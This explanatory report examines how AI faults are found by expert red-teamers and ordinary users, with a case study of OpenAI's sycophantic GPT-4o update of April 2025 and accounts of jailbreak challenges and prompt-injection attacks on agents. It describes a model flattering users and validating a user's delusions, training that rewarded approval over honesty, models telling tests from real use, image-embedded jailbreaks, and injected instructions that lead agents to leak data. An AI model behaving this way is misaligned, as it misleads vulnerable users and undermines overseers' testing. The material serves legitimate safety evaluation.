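# Expert red-teamers and ordinary users as sources of evidence about AI failures

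## Who tests AI systems, and how a failure becomes evidence

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots learn about faults from two groups. Before release, they ask testers, many of them specialists, to look for faults. After release, they hear from ordinary users who run into faults by accident while getting help with a letter or a recipe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even a rare fault can reach many people. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, in part because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

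Someone must nevertheless decide whether a system is safe enough to release. A developer can set out the grounds for that decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use is specified because risk depends on it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by people who test AI products at Microsoft, gives the example of a language model that poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

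### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and capability hazards

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer is anyone given the task of attacking the system, whether an expert or not. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in wargames. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from them. The term is still used loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises at AI companies and a hacking conference and found that they differed in purpose, team and method.

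Much red-teaming consists of looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a simple one for a model that takes both text and images. The model usually refused when they typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they sent a picture with malicious instructions written across it.

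A capability hazard is an ability of the model that could enable severe harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are separate from capability hazards, since a model with only basic knowledge of chemistry can provide little dangerous information even after its safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

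### Who the person is and what the person does

Whether a person is an expert is separate from whether they are attacking an AI system or using it, though discussions of AI testing often conflate the two. An expert has a relevant skill, such as computer security or medicine. Both experts and non-experts can attack a system, by trying to make it fail, or use it, by trying to get something useful out of it. This makes four combinations.

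Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts to attack it, mostly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Non-experts can also attack AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues describe how Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly".

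Experts also use AI systems in their own work. Software engineers at Anthropic use the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, so they have a chance to notice when it gets worse. OpenAI likewise has expert testers who try a new model and judge its behaviour before release. In the fourth combination, which is by far the most common, a person with no special skill asks a chatbot for something they need, such as a packed lunch without nuts, and isn't trying to test it.

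A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) shows how much the evidence from a test depends on the task testers are given. Red-teamers and field testers used the same meal-planning application, and the same person could have filled either role. NIST told the red-teamers to get the application to produce recipes that broke a user's dietary restrictions. It told the field testers, people recruited to use a system for realistic tasks, to plan a meal that respected their own restrictions. Afterwards, NIST asked the red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and asked the field testers whether the information seemed accurate and whether they would cook the meal.

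Experts can also play the part of ordinary users. Microsoft's red team has held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as someone who has lost a loved one or who speaks of self-harm. In another exercise, the team played an average user of an image generator. They wrote prompts about "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. An expert playing a user knows what a fault looks like but still has to guess what a grieving person would write and how long they would keep writing.

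### What arrives from ordinary users

Ratings and usage figures are the most plentiful evidence. Companies count approving and disapproving clicks and track how often people return. They also run A/B tests, which give two versions of a model to different users and compare the resulting ratings and usage. These figures measure what people liked, so they are poor at exposing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Users may give a falsehood a good rating because it pleases them.

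Complaints are fewer and more informative, since a user who complains usually describes what went wrong. They are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people encountered it and didn't report it. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) explains that regulatory guidance explicitly advises companies not to use the rate of such reports to say how common a side effect is.

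Conversation logs, the stored records of what users and models wrote to each other, also contain failures that nobody complained about. They allow estimates of prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company added that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. Access to logs can also be an obstacle. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its own privacy controls hampered engineers investigating users' reports during an earlier run of faults in its models.

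Trials that recruit participants, such as field tests, cost more per conversation and cover far fewer people, but the organisers know how many people took part and can ask each of them what happened next. NIST expects field tests, alongside other testing, to show what content people encountered, whether it helped or harmed them, how often, and who was affected. However, recruits with an assigned task may behave differently from people with a real problem.

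### From failure to evidence

Before anyone can use a failure as evidence, someone must encounter the conditions that trigger it, someone must recognise it as a failure, and someone must report it. A decision-maker must then give the report weight.

A bug in Claude Code from the spring of 2026 shows how evidence can be lost at each of these points. The bug harmed quality, not safety, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents it unusually well. On March 26 the company shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once. A coding mistake made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

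The bug was triggered by an hour's pause, which few tests include. The change that introduced it passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Users did encounter it, when the assistant forgot things, repeated itself or made odd choices of tools. Coding assistants sometimes do all of these without such a bug, so a user could see the failure and put it down to chance. Users who recognised the failure but just opened a new session left no report.

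Anthropic at first found the reports it received hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Two other changes affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. The company fixed the bug on April 10, fifteen days after shipping it, and credited the users who had sent in feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

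Safety failures can be even harder to trigger and recognise. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones, so a tester who stops after ten messages may never see them weaken. The company has also written that some risk becomes clear only over time, from subtle signals spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

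Red-teamers and ordinary users tend to miss evidence of AI failures at different stages. Red-teamers recognise and report faults as part of their job, so the main risk is that they never do what a user would do and never see the failures that would result. Users are numerous enough to encounter nearly every condition a product allows. When their evidence is lost, it is usually because they didn't recognise a failure or didn't report it.

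### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rarity alone can keep a failure out of a test. Take a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each conversation then has a probability of 0.9999 of passing without it. If the conversations are independent of one another, the probability that 5,000 test conversations all pass is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.61. The probability of catching the failure at least once is the remainder:

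1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.39

The testers have a 39% chance of seeing the failure even once. To raise that chance to 95% they would need about 30,000 conversations.

A product with 100 million conversations would produce the failure about 10,000 times. If one in ten affected users recognised it, and one in twenty of those reported it, the developer would receive about 50 reports, mixed in with unrelated complaints.

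Developers have usually run n test conversations without seeing a failure and want to know how common the failure could still be. A rule used in medicine gives an upper limit. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which they addressed to surgeons who claimed to operate without complications, and credited the formula to Hanley.

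The 3 comes from treating a clean run of n tests as implausible if its probability is below 5%. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible then satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 5,000 clean conversations the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Over 100 million conversations, that rate would produce 60,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but a developer whose only evidence is 5,000 clean conversations cannot claim, at the usual level of confidence, that the product will fail fewer than 60,000 times. To lower the limit to 100 failures, the developer would need 3 million clean conversations. Whether 60,000 failures are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. That many clumsy recipes might be tolerable, but for a capability hazard a single failure may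 be too many.

These figures are also too favourable to the test, because they are calculated as if nobody overlooks a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the people who check the 5,000 conversations recognise only half of the failures in them, the chance of finding any falls from 39% to 22% and the ceiling doubles to 120,000.

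Independence between trials also matters. Suppose 50 testers hold 100 conversations each, and the failure depends on the person, so some people would meet it repeatedly and others never would. The test then has a sample size of 50, not 5,000, and could miss a failure that affects 6% of users (3/50).

Above all, the testers must behave like users. If a failure takes a hundred messages to develop and every test conversation stops at ten, the chance of catching it is zero, however many conversations the developer runs. Red-teaming results do not fit into the formula either. An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce a harmful or forbidden output, so it does not measure how often such outputs occur in ordinary use. However, one successful attack proves that the failure is possible, even if thousands of other conversations pass without it.

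Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish these two ways for a test to miss a failure: its queries may differ from real ones, or there may simply be too few of them. They note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their remedy for small numbers starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer today has some probability, perhaps a tiny one, of getting a harmful answer tomorrow. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

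1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which reduces to the earlier formula when every query carries the same risk. In practice a few queries carry most of it. The researchers therefore estimate the probability for each test query, take the ten highest and extend the trend to a larger number of queries. In one set of trials, on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000. For 86% of the forecasts the answer was within a factor of ten of the true value. The method presupposes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones, so it can make up for a small test but not for testers who write unlike users.

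## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but users in an A/B test had liked the new version, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' preference.

Few AI companies have explained a release decision in as much detail as OpenAI explained this one. It first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it on May 2 with a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, the New York Times published an account from inside the company, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which it had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

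### How OpenAI reviewed its updates

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single candidate, which went through several kinds of checks.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

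OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might do, but also covered the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as a question about suicide. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

Red-teaming was also part of the safety evaluations. OpenAI reserved it for frontier models (the most capable new ones) and risky new product surfaces (new ways for people to use a model). A personality update to a year-old model apparently fit neither category. Red-teamers might have missed the sycophancy anyway, because they usually look for forbidden answers, and lavish praise for a business plan is not forbidden.

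The expert testers were experienced model designers at OpenAI who were very familiar with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They spent significant time talking to each new model to judge whether it came across as helpful and respectful. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" and acknowledged that they were partly a matter of taste. The sessions were meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests would miss.

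In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate model to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

### The change in training

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

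The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It also made better use of the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A new signal can have this effect without anyone intending it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If user approval gets 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though the main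 signal still counts for more than twice as much as user approval. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

Clicks are also an awkward signal because they come from the people who wrote the prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a poet is less likely than a stranger to object when a chatbot praises the poem too much.

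### From the A/B test to the rollback

OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of the update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the New York Times that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT treated return rates as an important measure.

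Lambert wrote in May 2025 that AI companies were not training their models to keep people coming back. People who led behaviour training at several laboratories had given Lambert the impression that they weren't thinking about retention at all. Even if that is true of the trainers, a product team that picks the candidate model with the best return rate is still selecting for retention.

The vibe check on HH went less well. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the version felt off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and a good A/B result because of what it later called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch.

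The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Complaints started immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several more worrying examples. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user reported that after an hour's conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

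OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours and finished on April 29. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

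The restored version was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was an update from late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an earlier version. It told the public that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior", which was true only in comparison with HH.

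Users had sent warnings before HH was released to the public. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

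### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI and the New York Times differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

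Both accounts could be accurate. A team can discuss a problem on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding in the launch review, and OpenAI's "expert testers" may have included people outside Model Behavior. There is also reason to be cautious about both. OpenAI wrote its version within a week of an embarrassing decision, and ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a clear one. The employees spoke months later, some anonymously, and once events have confirmed a warning, people tend to remember it as clearer than it was.

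If OpenAI's account is right, the testers encountered the fault without fully recognising it, and a sycophancy test or even a line on a checklist might have prevented the launch. If the newspaper's account is right, the testers recognised the fault and reported it, but decision-makers gave the report too little weight. A new test would help less in that case, although a poor score is harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something is wrong.

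On either account, OpenAI knew about the general risk. It acknowledges that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the launch process. That process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

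### Whether the users were wrong

The software developer Simon Willison comes close to concluding that the experts were right and the users wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post that shares its title with the post-mortem, he thinks the biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts' vibe checks.

The experts deserve some of this credit, but only some of them raised concerns, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to versions that turn out fine. That rate matters because a tester who objected to every launch would be right about all the bad ones. The users in the A/B test were not wrong about anything OpenAI had asked them. They showed which answers they preferred and whether they came back, but they were not asked whether the praise was honest.

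Other users then found the fault within three days. This is the best evidence here for relying on the public, but the users who found it were not a random sample. The New York Times describes them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Some, like the inventor of the soggy cereal cafe, deliberately gave the model bad ideas to see whether it would praise them, which is effectively red-teaming. People who took the praise at face value had no reason to complain. Posting the answers in public probably helped too, because a compliment on one's own idea may seem deserved until one sees many screenshots of equally warm compliments on terrible ideas.

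Public complaints were also a poor way to detect milder sycophancy. Users caught HH, the extreme version, over a weekend, but its predecessor, GG, had been in use for about a month without forcing a rollback and became the default again after HH was withdrawn.

The best explanation is that the A/B test measured how much people liked the model, and they liked its sycophancy. Georgetown Law cites research in which people preferred convincingly written flattery to correct answers a meaningful share of the time. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up clicks to help train the model and then to help judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would pass. A larger test would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

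This is a weakness of the measure, however, not of A/B testing itself. A company can check a sample of the answers in such a test for sycophancy, as OpenAI did for its next major model, GPT-5.

### How much a good A/B result should count

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose 10% of candidate versions are seriously sycophantic. Expert testers flag 60% of the sycophantic versions and 15% of the others. A/B results are good for 90% of the sycophantic versions, because people enjoy flattery, and for 70% of the others.

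Out of 2,000 versions, 200 are faulty. The testers flag 120 of these, and 108 of the 120 also get good A/B results. Of the 1,800 sound versions, the testers flag 270, and 189 of those get good A/B results. A company that sees both a flag and a good A/B result is therefore looking at one of 297 versions, of which 108 are faulty:

108 / (108 + 189) ≈ 0.36

With the testers' flag alone, the chance of a serious fault would be 120 out of 390, or about 31%. The good A/B result raises it slightly, to about 36%.

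This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A result multiplies the odds of a fault by how many times more often it occurs with faulty versions than with sound ones. A flag occurs with 60% of faulty versions and 15% of sound ones, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A good A/B result occurs with 90% of sycophantic versions and 70% of sound ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.3. OpenAI treated the good A/B result as a reason to override its testers, but on these numbers it slightly supported their concerns.

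The calculation assumes that flags and A/B results are independent among faulty versions and among sound ones. But the most flattering versions may be both the easiest for testers to notice and the most popular, which would raise the figure above 36%. A warm but honest version might also draw both a flag and good ratings, which would lower it.

Other inputs give very different answers:

| What changes | Testers flag (faulty / sound) | Good A/B result (faulty / sound) | Chance of a fault after a flag and a good A/B result |
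|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% / 15% | 90% / 70% | 36% |
| Only 2% of versions are faulty | 60% / 15% | 90% / 70% | 9.5% |
| Testers flag half of the sound versions | 60% / 50% | 90% / 70% | 15% |
| Testers rarely flag sound versions | 60% / 5% | 90% / 70% | 63% |
| Users dislike the fault | 60% / 15% | 10% / 70% | 6% |

The last row describes a fault such as slow or forgetful answers. Few versions with that fault would do well in an A/B test, so a good result is strong evidence against it. The chance of a fault falls to 6%, below the initial 10%, and the A/B test rightly outweighs the testers. With testers this accurate, the chance falls below 10% whenever fewer than 17.5% of faulty versions would get a good A/B result.

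A company therefore needs to know what kind of fault its testers suspect. User approval is reassuring if testers think the model is forgetful, because users would notice that. But if testers think the model flatters people, users can be expected to approve whether or not the testers are right. When a tester reports only that a version "feels off", the company can't tell which case it is in, which is one more reason the disagreement about the Slack channel matters.

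Whether 36% is too high depends on the harm each mistake would do. Holding a version back makes sense if the expected harm from launching a faulty one exceeds the expected loss from delaying a sound one. At 36%, the two are equal when a faulty launch does 1.75 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. At 6%, it would have to do almost 16 times as much.

### The case against letting unease block a launch

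A rule that any expert's unease stops a launch would block many sound versions. The testers in the example flag 195 of every 1,000 versions, and 135 of those are sound. Real testers may be better or worse than this, and nobody can tell which without records of their past warnings.

Lambert gives a sympathetic account of OpenAI's decision. Models often feel odd, and it can be very hard to work out why. Testers can also talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Many programmers, for example, thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because of its hallucinations and strange behaviour, but Lambert considers these faults minor. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of mostly favourable measurements to weigh against the testers' feeling, and AI researchers make their careers by improving measurements.

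Testers may also react to change itself. Someone who has spent months with one version will notice any shift in tone, and OpenAI says some of its testers were worried about tone and style. Testers differ from most users in other ways too. Lambert observes that many people at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so they can lose sight of what an average person experiences. Lambert even suggests that the April update may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and may have failed only at personal reflection and debate.

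These objections are strongest when the unease is vague. If a tester says a model agrees with everything, colleagues can check by pitching it absurd business ideas, or by asking the same factual question twice with opposite opinions attached and seeing whether the answer changes. The Model Spec already said that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

So a flag could require the company to investigate before launch without giving testers a veto. Suppose, again for illustration, that a quick sycophancy test catches 80% of faulty versions and clears 90% of sound ones. If the chance of a fault starts at 36%, failing the test would raise it to 82% and passing would lower it to 11%. OpenAI was still developing such tests in April 2025. It could have waited for one, but it saw the decision as a choice between good metrics and testers' impressions.

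### Whether other organisations discount their testers

Research on how companies treat warnings from testers is scarce. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, 15 of them in the formal study. Several described pressure to find fewer problems. One red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the people defending the system win, to avoid a lot of trouble later.

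Another team found that it could reach the controls of a weather prediction system and pause the sensors that supplied its data. Leaders who had at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design.

Ren and colleagues explain much of this by timing. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a delayed release. Status also matters. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns.

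The OpenAI case resembles these in its timing. According to the New York Times, Model Behavior gave its verdict after HH had already won the A/B test, so holding it back meant giving up the most popular candidate. OpenAI's testers were otherwise better placed. They were experienced designers, and neither account suggests that anyone told them to go easy on the model. But they had to argue about what was good for users against figures from users. Ren and colleagues found a related problem among red-teamers, who had so little contact with users that they struggled to speak for them.

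The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and most were attackers rather than people who design a model's personality. The interviews also mostly give the testers' side, and a manager might have remembered some of the same findings as trivial.

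### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this based on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

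OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing published in August 2025, included tests for sycophancy. In an offline test on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers and found that sycophancy was less common with the GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

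The live result is more convincing than the offline one. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a better offline score might partly reflect the model learning to satisfy that kind of scoring. Real conversations are a harder test, though an automated judge with the same flaws as the training score could miss sycophancy in both settings. OpenAI reported only the relative fall in live traffic, so it is unclear how common sycophancy was before or after.

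Some users disliked the change and told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still faced the pressure that had favoured HH in April, but it now had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against it.

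OpenAI's later tests focused more on how sycophancy affects vulnerable people. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. It added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

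By March 2026 OpenAI was also using language models to play users in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes results from these simulated users, but has no separate sycophancy test among its baseline safety evaluations.

The same card introduced a check closer to what was missing in April 2025. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations, deletes the last answer in each and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counts the failures. This combines the realism of an A/B test with a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method has already informed launch decisions.

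*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after release. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

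Sycophancy is not among the 20 kinds of failure that Williams and colleagues tracked. The closest is emotional reliance, which they forecast poorly for GPT-5.4. They predicted 10.6 failures per 100,000 answers, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6, but measured 32.1 after release. The method regenerates only one answer per conversation, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. HH's flattery was neither rare nor slow to develop, so a grader for sycophancy would probably have detected it.

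OpenAI has kept using most of these methods. It estimated failure rates on realistic traffic again for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a section on simulated users with mental health problems and, under hallucinations, a section on how the model performs in cases that users had flagged. Both sections appear again in the October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore now uses complaints from ordinary users as test material, at least for factual errors. The Astra card's sections on health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it under another name.

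OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' judgement is harder to check. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, had not arranged for independent verification, and had not said who approved the April launch. System cards don't provide this evidence, because OpenAI publishes them for models it releases, so a version that its testers blocked would probably leave no public trace.

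## Expert red-teaming of safeguards and dangerous capabilities

Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because they could see it in the answers and had no reason to hide it. They are less likely to expose a dangerous capability, because few people ever ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and anyone who gets useful help will keep quiet about it. A developer that relied on users for evidence might first learn of the hazard from an attack. Developers therefore recruit skilled people to make the dangerous requests first, often on versions the public can't yet use.

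### Anthropic's jailbreak challenges

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate models, called classifiers, screen the user's messages and the main model's answers. To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. It asked for a universal method because someone building a weapon needs many answers, so a trick that works once is of limited use.

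Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none of them succeeded. But the early version of the defence refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power, so Anthropic revised it. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the revised defence.

Anthropic then opened the revised system to the public for a week in February 2025. The test had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind.

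The two challenges are not cleanly comparable, because they used different versions of the defence and different questions. Still, a developer that had stopped after the first could have truthfully announced that thousands of hours of expert attack had produced no universal jailbreak. That result would have been a poor guide to the next version, for which attackers found one within a week.

### Attacks on AI agents

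An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as sending email or making payments. Someone can attack it indirectly by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection, and the victim is often an ordinary user who sees nothing unusual.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a public competition to attack AI agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded in making an agent break a rule it had been given, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden transaction.

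The organisers turned the strongest attacks into a standard test and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of them showed most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

A smaller team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body, also found weaknesses in an agent when it tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's own account, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and built a demonstration attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business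 day.

### Biosecurity tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Specialists can also test parts of a system that users never reach. SecureBio, an independent group that assesses biological risks from AI, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The group received access on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

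OpenAI gave SecureBio three versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the public version, classifiers screen for dangerous biology, and the model is also trained to refuse. The second version had the classifiers switched off, and the third had neither protection. This let SecureBio measure the model's capabilities separately from its tendency to refuse.

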